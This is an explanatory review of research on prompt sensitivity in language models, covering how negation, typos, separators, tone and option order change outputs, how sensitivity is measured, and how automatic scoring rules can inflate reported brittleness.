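# Why small changes to a prompt can change a language model's output, and what this means for reliability

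## What counts as a small change, and when is a large effect a fault?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's output changes when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing what it asks. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict how a text continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and the prompt is the text a person gives them. Typing errors, lower-case letters, a paraphrase or a new order of examples can all change the reply. This affects how far people can trust tests of these models, because testers usually word each question only one way and treat the answer as a fact about the model.

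Some small edits should change the reply. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that answers "Madrid" to the first and "Paris" to the second is correct. Another one-word edit, from *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), had an effect that looks more like a fault. When a model was partway through writing out its reasoning, the researchers deleted one earlier "and", and the model's most likely next word changed from "complete" to "significant".

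### From context to text

The context is everything the model receives before it answers: system instructions, examples, documents and the user's message. Software first cuts it into tokens, which are usually words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network processes them all and, at the position of the last token, produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

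p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature, *T*, flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares sampling to rolling an enormous die on which more likely words have more sides. With either method, the new token is added to the context and the process repeats until the model produces a stop marker.

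How easily a greedy choice changes depends on the margin, the gap between the two highest logits. At a temperature of one, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their logits, so the margin can be calculated from published probabilities. In the example from Jiang and colleagues, "complete" had a probability of 14.4% and "significant" 12.1%, a margin of about 0.17. Removing the "and" lowered "complete" to 8.5% and left "significant" at 12.1%, which put "complete" about 0.35 behind. The edit therefore moved the gap by roughly half a logit. Under greedy decoding, that changes the word from "complete" to "significant" every time. Under sampling, the chance of writing "complete" drops by about six percentage points, and even before the edit the model would have written some other word than these two in nearly three runs out of four. The same shift in logits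 can look large or small in the output, depending on the decoding rule and the original margin.

### Words that have to matter

A minimal edit changes one or a few tokens, or one short instruction, and leaves the rest of the context alone. The edit is meaning-changing if it alters what the prompt asks or what is true, so that the right answer may change too. The classic examples are Winograd schemas, named after a sentence pair in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators.

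*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the history of a test of machine understanding that the computer scientist Hector Levesque built from such pairs. The two sentences may differ only in a word or two, and easy cues must not give the answer away. Levesque's rules exclude a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random. Any clue that does not depend on the differing word points to the same noun in both sentences, so it is wrong in one of them. A model that ignored that word would score 50% on average, the same as guessing.

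At a 2016 competition, no system did much better than that. By late 2019, the best scored above 90%. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the challenge, acknowledge that this success did not amount to common-sense reasoning. But it did require systems to change their output when a single word changed the meaning, which any language model should be able to do.

The opposite fault is a failure to react to a word that matters. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reported both faults. Models changed their responses after irrelevant rewording, and sometimes performed just as well when the instructions were irrelevant or misleading. More recent models still often fail to react to negation. Yoon and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Across eight models, the original answer was repeated in 37 to 71% of cases.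 The rate was about 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, both commercial models of 2026. Some of these repeated answers may be charitable readings, since a person asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" in a chat might also take the "not" for a slip. The researchers screened their questions for grammar and ambiguity, but that doesn't quite rule this out.

A charitable reading of the prompt does not explain everything, because the model repeated its original answer more often when it had been more confident of it. This would make sense if "not" pushes the model in the right direction, but too weakly to overturn an answer it strongly prefers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports results consistent with this explanation. Most of the models it tested were near perfect on affirmative prompts and all were much worse on negated ones, even though a separate measure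 showed that the negation registered internally.

A model can also be at fault for changing its output too little when an edit as small as one letter changes the meaning. Schröder and colleagues asked people and models to rate the ethics of short scenarios from −4 to +4. People gave an average rating of −2.94 when a man cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" and +0.48 when he does it "to shave him". GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, gave −3.90 and −3.82. Across all 30 scenarios, the average human rating changed by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Many of the edited sentences are bizarre (a neighbour offers to help paint a dog), but the researchers had warned both people and models that the strange wording was deliberate.

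*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced the contrast set, a systematic way to look for this fault. Experts take an item from an existing test and make small edits that typically change the right answer. For example, if a sentence says an astronaut followed a normal career progression "once" she was picked, changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. The model counts as consistent only if it answers every item in the set correctly, including the original. On ordinary accuracy, a model that gives the same answer to both versions can still score half, because it gets one of them right.

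In trials by Gardner and colleagues, a grammar parser that scored 95.7% on a standard test got only 17.3% of its contrast sets entirely right. It almost never changed its analysis when the deciding phrase changed. On a reading test that involves arithmetic, a leading system of the time scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones, while people who tried four of the other datasets lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points. Those systems are long obsolete, but the method still applies. It can reveal faults but can't rule them out, because a model may pass every edit the experts thought of and fail on the next one. Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples as almost the reverse of contrast sets, since an adversarial example changes the model's decision while the right answer stays the same.

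### Edits that should not matter, and questions with no single answer

A meaning-preserving edit is a minimal edit that a competent reader would say leaves the request unchanged. This definition relies on human judgment, which is fallible. Jiang and colleagues showed annotators 150 words that a model, when asked, had labelled irrelevant, although deleting each one had changed the model's next word. The annotators agreed that 87% were superfluous, so about one in eight may have contributed to the meaning. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) provides a clearer case, in which accuracy on the same content differs greatly depending on whether a negation appears as a prefix or as the separate word "not".

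In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) object to much of the evidence from paraphrases because different answers don't show a fault if the two versions might reasonably be read differently. They instead use pairs of prompts for which logic determines how the answers should relate. For example, they give a model either "The hospital should override the refusal" or the same sentence with "should not", and ask whether it agrees. The model should agree with one version and disagree with the other, so that its verdict on the hospital stays the same.

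Across 14 dilemmas, four small models were scored as favouring the action 24% of the time when the statement said "should" and 77% of the time when it said "should not". The paper counts disagreement with a "should not" statement as favouring the action. In their raw replies, the models disagreed with 76% of the affirmative statements and 77% of the negated ones. Adding "not" therefore hardly changed the replies in aggregate, and the apparent instability in the models' moral verdicts is largely a failure to respond to that word. Human coders also found that the agree-or-disagree scoring overstated real endorsement by 38%, so the swing from 24% to 77% is an upper bound on the change in endorsement.

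An underspecified prompt leaves open what the task is or what form the answer should take, so several answers are defensible. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, give the example of asking whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. The question doesn't specify which students, and someone thinking of engineering students may say laptop. A rewording that suggests one group may therefore reasonably change the answer.

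One test of a model's recommendation separates edits that shouldn't change it from edits that may. The test first repeats the unchanged prompt, because a model that samples may contradict itself without any edit. It then rewords the question or swaps the options, and any reversal counts against the recommendation. Finally, it narrows or widens the situation, where a reversal only shows how broadly the recommendation applies. People seem able to tell these kinds of edits apart. In a check on 24 edited prompts, most of the 18 raters put 23 of them in the intended class.

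Real prompts can still fall between the classes. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models the same table of gene measurements with two nearly identical requests for a ranked top 20. For some models the two lists barely overlapped, even when repeating either request produced nearly the same list each time. The requests differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the gap may come from models following that difference. Separate experiments address how much of measured sensitivity comes from loose prompts like these.

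### In proportion to the information

Psychologists have debated the same problem in people. Shoppers rate beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". The traditional view is that this is irrational, because the two descriptions are logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie reply in the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* that logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information. Speakers tend to mention whichever attribute stands out, so a listener can learn something from their choice of words.

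Recent experiments on 1,593 people support them. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which imply that boys are the standard. Readers who were better at working out what a speaker's phrasing implies tended to be more swayed by the word order. Models learn from text written by people with these habits. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes the same point about grading instructions. Asking for "clear and easy" text instead of "clear" text hints that ease is in doubt and may make the grading stricter.

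Strict invariance is therefore too blunt a demand. The better standard is that an effect is a fault when it is out of proportion to the information in the edit. Probability theory gives this a definite form. Suppose a reader must choose between answers A and B. The wording should multiply the odds on A by

P(wording | A is right) / P(wording | B is right)

If writers would use a wording equally often under two possibilities, the likelihood ratio is one and the wording should not change the odds between them. "75% lean" has a ratio a little above one in favour of good beef. Deleting the "and" shifted the odds between "complete" and "significant" by a factor of about 1.7. A shift of that size isn't absurd as a fact about English phrasing, so a changed word in mid-sentence is weak evidence of a fault, while a changed final answer is much stronger evidence.

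Nobody has measured these ratios for most edits, so a competent reader has to estimate them, and the standard is clear in extreme cases but less clear in between. It covers both faults, since changing the output too little when "not" is added is as disproportionate as changing it too much when "and" is added. The direction of the change also matters. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, argue that the size of a shift reveals little until one knows which judgment the prompt pushed towards. The right level of sensitivity also varies by task. For *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021), volunteers looked for separate places in a text where changing the words would flip the correct label, and the number they found depended on the input and the task.

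### Tone of voice and the order of options

A curt message suggests hurry or annoyance, so a shorter reply would be proportionate. But tone carries no information about the answer to an exam question. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. ChatGPT-4o scored 80.8% on the very polite versions and 84.8% on the very rude ones, a difference equivalent to two questions.

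*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the opposite tendency in three other models. Neutral or very polite prompts gave higher accuracy than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, though only some of the differences were statistically significant, and none of those were for Gemini. *Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later paper with the same short title as Dobariya and Kumar's, reports that a newer Gemini model did best when threatened. Any real effect of tone on accuracy here is a fault by the standard of proportion, but the effect appears to be small, with no consistent direction.

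When a prompt contains competing instructions, a large effect from a small change is not necessarily a fault. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) tested 400 framing phrases on five models and found systematic shifts in which of two instructions the model prioritized. If a phrase conveys urgency, it is evidence of what the writer cares about, and a sensible assistant would shift its priorities somewhat in response.

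The order of options seems easier to judge, because an option's position in a shuffled exam carries no information. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) defines position bias as a preference for certain orderings regardless of what the options contain. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the choices in the American law-school admission test. The strongest models changed their answers on 0.5 to 6.2% of items, and small models on 25 to 30%. Accuracy hardly moved, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The paper attributes the small models' changes to randomness. If that is right, the shuffle did not cause those changes, and running the same order twice would produce about as many.

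A list that a user wrote is different because the user may have put their favourite first. If someone asks whether to take the job in Leeds or the one in Bristol, a model that leans slightly towards Leeds when everything else is balanced has not obviously gone wrong. Vardi and Sedoc use a stricter test, in which a recommendation has no warrant if swapping the options reverses it even once. That seems fair for advice that someone will act on, because a preference that the order of two names can reverse is too weak to be much of a recommendation.

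## How large are the effects, and how are they measured?

Published figures for prompt sensitivity range from a fraction of a percentage point to 76 points. The models and the edits differ between studies, but so do the measures, and two measures can give opposite verdicts on the same answers. Suppose a model answers four yes-or-no questions under three wordings of one instruction, and the right answer is always "yes":

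| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Question 2 | yes | no | no |
| Question 3 | no | yes | no |
| Question 4 | no | no | yes |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The simplest measure is the spread, the best score minus the worst across a set of equivalent prompts. Here the spread is zero, and so is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of the scores from their mean. But the flip rate, the share of answers that change between two wordings, is 50% for every pair. Accuracy stays the same because gains and losses cancel out, as they nearly did in the shuffled law-school test. However, accuracy can't move by ten points unless at least 10% of the answers change.

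Another weakness of the spread is that it can only grow as researchers try more prompts. If scores vary like draws from a bell curve, the expected spread is about 3.1 standard deviations for ten prompts and 4.1 for thirty. A study that tests more prompts will therefore tend to report a larger spread for the same model.

### Measures that follow individual answers

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, proposed an index called PromptSensiScore. For each question, it compares the model's mark *Y* under every pair of prompts *p* and *q*:

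S = Σ |Y(p) − Y(q)| / (number of pairs)

The index is the average of *S* over all questions. *Y* is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, or a quality grade between zero and one for open-ended tasks. With right-or-wrong marking, the index equals the share of questions whose answers switch between right and wrong, averaged over all pairs of prompts. Zhuo and colleagues generally treat a value below 0.1 as a sign of robustness.

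Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, split the variance in a model's marks into two parts. V(item) comes from some questions being harder than others, and V(prompt) comes from the same question getting different marks under different prompts. Their brittleness score is the second part's share of the total:

brittleness = V(prompt) / (V(item) + V(prompt))

In one study, prompts accounted for up to half of the variance for some models. The study ran each prompt only once, so V(prompt), the variance attributed to prompts, also includes any randomness in the model's answers, and the study describes it as an upper bound.

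A developer who uses a model to sort text into categories may not have the right answers to hand. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, designed a measure for this situation. Let p(c) be the model's average probability of choosing category *c* across many rewordings, and *C* the number of categories. The sensitivity for one item is the entropy of these probabilities, scaled to run from zero to one:

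sensitivity = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) / ln C

It is zero if every rewording produces the same category and one if the choices are spread evenly. A companion measure, consistency, does need the right answers. It takes two items that belong in the same category, with average probabilities p(c) and q(c), and asks how similarly the model treats them:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

For the four questions above, the measures come out as follows.

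| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 50% − 50% | 0 |
| Standard deviation | three equal scores | 0 |
| Flip rate | 2 of 4 answers, for any two wordings | 50% |
| PromptSensiScore | (0 + ⅔ + ⅔ + ⅔) / 4 | 0.50 |
| Brittleness | (1/6) / (1/12 + 1/6) | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity | (0 + 0.92 + 0.92 + 0.92) / 4 | 0.69 |
| Consistency | average over all pairs of questions | 0.75 |

Errica and colleagues interpret sensitivity and consistency together. If a model is sensitive but consistent, rewordings cause the same mistakes on every item of a category, and the prompt probably needs work. If it is sensitive and inconsistent, the mistakes differ from item to item, and a better prompt may not help. Low sensitivity alone does not guarantee quality. When Llama 3, an open model from Meta, sorted scientific papers by field, its sensitivity was only 0.04, meaning that rewording hardly changed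 its answers, including the wrong ones. It scored about 0.63 out of 1 on a standard measure of classification accuracy.

All of these measures miss changes in the model's confidence that stop short of changing the answer. POSIX, an index from Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, uses probabilities instead. A model gives responses y₁ to yₙ to equivalent prompts x₁ to xₙ. For every pair, the index measures how much the probability of a response changes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it:

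ψ = 1/(N(N−1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log( P(yⱼ|xᵢ) / P(yⱼ|xⱼ) )|

*N* is the number of prompts, and Lⱼ is the length of response yⱼ in tokens. Dividing by Lⱼ keeps long responses from counting for more. POSIX is the average of ψ over a dataset. If two prompts both produce the one-token answer "B", with a probability of 80% under one and 40% under the other, the flip rate is zero but ψ is ln 2, or about 0.69. The index also tends to rise when the prompts produce more distinct responses, when the prompts are more evenly divided among those responses, or when the responses differ more in meaning.

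Chatterjee and colleagues calculated this sensitivity score for eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the chat version of Llama 3 scored 0.09 for spelling errors, 0.13 for paraphrases and 1.05 for changes to the template, the fixed layout around the question. If the logarithms in the score are natural ones, a new template typically changed the probability of a response by a factor of 2.9 per token, and a spelling error changed it by a factor of 1.09. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the largest effect for six of the eight models.

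### From 76 points to a single space

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks in which only the prompt's layout varied: capital letters, spacing, the style of numbering, and the punctuation between a label such as "Passage" and the text after it. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, scored 76 points higher with the best layout than with the worst.

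The typical spread was smaller than in that extreme case. With ten random layouts per task, the median was 7.5 points across three sizes of LLaMA-2 and two Falcon models. For GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. A typical spread of six to eight points is still larger than many differences researchers use to rank models. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse the result by at least as much.

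Later surveys extended this to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Mizrahi and colleagues of 20 models on 39 tasks, with 6.5 million test instances, in which paraphrases changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. It also cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.4% with the worst prompt.

Many answers can change while accuracy stays almost the same. The clearest real example is in Salinas and Morstatter's *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024). They gave ChatGPT 11,000 items from 11 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or toxic comments, and made small additions to the prompt. Adding a single space at the beginning or the end changed more than 500 predictions. Accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.5% with the space at the beginning and 78.4% with it at the end, a net loss of roughly 10 to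 20 correct answers.

Someone who uses a model to flag comments would see almost the same accuracy, but the model would flag comments from a different set of people. The space may not have caused all 500 changes, because commercial services don't always return the same answer to the same prompt, even at the temperature of zero that Salinas and Morstatter used to make the outputs repeatable. Errica and colleagues call this behaviour "quasi-deterministic".

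These early studies disagree about what reduces sensitivity to prompt changes. Zhuo and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was the most robust of the eight models they tested, but three Qwen1.5 models of very different sizes were about equally sensitive. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped more reliably, and most of the benefit came from the first example. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that a single example almost always lowered sensitivity. But Sclar and colleagues still found large spreads with one example and with five.

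### Thirty ways to separate the examples

A prompt with several worked examples needs a separator between them, which is another formatting choice. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators (a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols) while keeping the examples and questions the same. They used the benchmarks MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning). The table gives the spread in percentage points for each model, with the number of parameters in billions (B) where it is public.

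| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

Gemma's MMLU score was 60.2% when exclamation marks separated the examples in the prompt and 30.8% when question marks did. Guessing would give about 25%. Su and colleagues compare gaps of this size to three years of progress on the benchmark.

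Some of the largest spreads come from one or two characters. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with the question mark and 48.9% with the colon, but between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28 characters. Without those two, its spread falls from 45.6 to 17.6 points. Gemma's spread on CommonsenseQA falls from 16.4 to 2.4 points without the question mark. Su and colleagues also scored GPT-4o differently from the open models, because OpenAI's service did not supply the probabilities they used for those models. They had to extract answers from generated text instead, and their first extraction rule failed. The choice of scoring rule may have inflated GPT-4o's spread.

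They found this sensitivity with ordinary separators too. Line breaks, the conventional choice, worked well for both Llama models, but on MMLU they left Gemma 6 points and Qwen nearly 13 points below their best scores. When sorting banking questions into categories, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 20% or 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

The evidence is mixed for Su and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are just as brittle as smaller ones. A fair summary would be that size brings no consistent improvement. From the 8-billion to the 70-billion version of Llama, the spread rose by 11 points on CommonsenseQA, but it fell slightly on MMLU and by more than half on ARC-Challenge. On MMLU, the standard deviation rose from 3.7 to 4.1 even though the spread fell.

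They also write that the right separator can put any model in the lead. Their detailed MMLU scores for the three small models support only a weaker claim. Qwen comes first with 25 of the characters and Gemma with five, including the line break, but Llama never does. This is still a problem, because an evaluator could make either Qwen or Gemma win by choosing the separator.

One remedy they tested was adding a line identifying the character that separates the examples. This raised average scores on every benchmark, with the largest gain for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, from 29.9% to 57.8%. The spread often failed to shrink, though they present the result as a gain in robustness. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, it grew from 29 to 46 points because some separators benefited far more than others. The large gain in the average suggests that the model had often failed to identify where one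 example ended and the next began. The attention patterns they examined in the model are consistent with this.

### Synonyms, sentence structure and clinical questions

Most recent studies rewrite the question itself, which is closer to what users do but makes it harder to be sure that the meaning hasn't changed. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of rewriting on 23 models, from tiny open ones to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A language model either replaced words with synonyms or kept the words and changed the grammar, for instance from active to passive.

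On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and changing the grammar lowered it by 1.6. The gap was narrower on SQuAD, where models find answers in a Wikipedia passage. There, synonyms lowered a word-overlap score by 3.4 points and grammar changes lowered it by 2.7. Kostić and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract knowledge of language.

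Another explanation is that the synonyms damaged some of the questions. In the paper's example about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" becomes "Ladder of necessities", and "Homeostatic regulation" becomes "Equilibrium regulation". A student who had learned the standard terms might well hesitate. Damaged questions would hurt every competent model about equally, and all 18 models that scored above 60% on the original MMLU questions lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, whatever their size or maker. This would also explain why the models' order on MMLU barely changed.

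Kostić and colleagues found that larger models' scores fell more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop in score. But the smallest models already scored at or below the level of guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. On the other two benchmarks, larger models' scores tended to fall less.

In the third benchmark, AMEGA, a judge model marks free-text answers to medical cases against clinical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case. Substituting synonyms lowered scores by an average of 1.25 points, and changing the grammar lowered them by 0.54. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) is less reassuring, and its abstract calls such unpredictability "unacceptable" in high-stakes settings. Alkaeed reworded about 100 medical exam questions for five models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and BioBERT, an older model for biomedical text.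 The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to about 96% when the vocabulary changed and to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed.

Those are losses of a few questions in a hundred, on models that were old by 2026. Some of the substitutions were also poor. "Fever" and "pyrexia" are synonyms, but another example replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. Neither study settles how safe the models are for clinical use, because neither reports a flip rate for the advice given to an individual patient, which a clinician needs to know.

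### 132,000 prompts

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used the most prompts of the 2026 studies here. The researchers took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each. A single model, Qwen-plus, answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok-4-fast graded the answers from 1 to 100. The researchers then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the grades for each instruction's 11 versions.

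Instructions with higher mean grades had more stable grades. The fitted line was

mean = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

and it accounted for 70% of the variance in the means. Xie and colleagues call this a "scaling law", which seems too strong. On a scale with a ceiling, the two quantities are tied together by arithmetic. If all 11 answers get 90, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation zero. If one of them drops to 20, the mean falls to about 84 and the standard deviation rises to about 20. Occasional failures alone would therefore produce a downward slope, whatever caused them.

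Many of the variants also went beyond minimal edits. Some buried the instruction in unrelated background, and others added vague phrases such as "roughly" or "if applicable". The grader compared every answer with the original instruction, so a model that sensibly followed a vaguer version could lose marks. The study measures how well a model handles messy requests in general more than how it responds to changes in single words.

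Stable instructions more often contained technical terms and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". When the researchers rewrote prompts to include these, the standard deviation of grades on coding tasks fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the mean rose. In creative writing, grades also varied less, but the mean fell from 78.9 to 72.6. These rewrites add information. In one example, a request for a function that sorts a list becomes a request for a particular algorithm, QuickSort, which leaves less room for the answers to differ.

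### Do newer models do better?

The best evidence on this comes from Romanou and colleagues, who ran the same tests on two commercial models from 2025 and on open models. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks and four groups of edits: errors within words, including odd spacing; padding, such as extra line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt; added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and paraphrases. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost to the most harmful edit in each group, averaged over the benchmarks.

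| Model | Errors within words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Errors within words lowered GPT-5's score as much as the smallest Llama's, which fits Romanou and colleagues' view that the commercial models are about as susceptible as the open ones. Their view doesn't hold for padding, the edit most similar to the formatting changes that caused such large effects in 2023, because both commercial models lost less than two points. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model wrote the paraphrases, and its standardized phrasing may be easier for other models to handle. They also used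 a judge model and, for the riskiest edits, three experts to check whether the edits preserved the meaning. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of cases.

Typing errors also lowered the score of a newer model, GPT-5.4, released in 2026. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, altered one character in 10% of the words in questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.4's score fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when the errors imitated hitting a neighbouring key, and to 85.8% when they swapped two adjacent letters. Fillers such as "um" and "you know" made the prompts longer but had almost no effect on the four open models in the main experiment.

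A careful typist would make fewer errors than one word in ten, and some of these errors change the meaning of the prompt. On arithmetic problems, where the open models' performance fell the most, most of the failures involved damaged numbers. A reader can tell that "porblem" means "problem" but has no way to know that 84 should have been 48, so some of that drop doesn't reflect a weakness in the model.

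Keyboard slips reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy more when it reasoned at length before answering. Its accuracy then fell from 90.5% to 75.8%, a loss of nearly 15 points instead of 9. The test used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference between the two modes is less certain than the losses. Romanou and colleagues had run GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and thought their results might therefore understate what it could do, but more reasoning may not help, at least with typing errors.

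## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from scoring rules and vague prompts?

Prompt studies produce too many answers to mark by hand, so researchers usually score them with simple automatic rules. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that these rules cause much of the sensitivity other researchers have reported. A new prompt may lead a model to give the same answer in a different form, and a rule that doesn't cover that form counts the answer as wrong.

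### Marking a right answer wrong

In log-likelihood scoring, a common rule, a program feeds in the question, looks up the probability of each candidate answer as the next token (for instance, the letters A to D), and takes the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. This works if the model was about to write a letter. But one of the prompts in Hua and colleagues' tests asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", and a model that follows this instruction will start with "I". Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives "I" a probability of 99.9%, "A" 0.002% and "B" 0.001%. The program records A, even if the model would have gone on to write "I have chosen option B".

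Rigid answer matching lets the model write, then compares its text with a reference answer. For NarrativeQA, a test about stories, the usual score counts shared words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*P* is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", the answer is correct, but both shares are one half, so the score is also one half.

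Other matching rules give no credit at all. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) used a program that searched each reply about a film review for the words "positive" and "negative", and counted the reply as a failure if it contained both. The reply "Positive, with nothing negative to report" would fail.

### Twelve templates and a judge model

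Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase standard prompts into 12 templates with different instructions, option labels and requested reply formats. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with greedy decoding. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the answers with the usual rule where one was available, and again with a judge model, which received the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decided whether the two answers matched.

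On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge model scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. Guessing would give 25%, and the average under the judge was also about 90%. It seems that log-likelihood scoring worked for some templates and failed for others, while the model answered about equally well on all of them.

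The order of the models became more stable too. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the rankings under two templates:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

Here *K* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation over all pairs of templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

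The table compares this with the other benchmarks. The last column comes from a separate check by human markers. The correlations on the three multiple-choice tests (the first three rows) cover only the four open models.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual rule | Rank correlation, judge model | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
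| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

On MATH, the judge made no difference because the usual scoring rule already treats equivalent expressions as equal. A careful rule can therefore do as well as a judge model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the open models stayed unstable even with the judge. Hua and colleagues also report a figure of 0.90 for that benchmark, but it includes the three commercial models, which are probably far enough ahead of the open ones that a new template rarely changes their rank.

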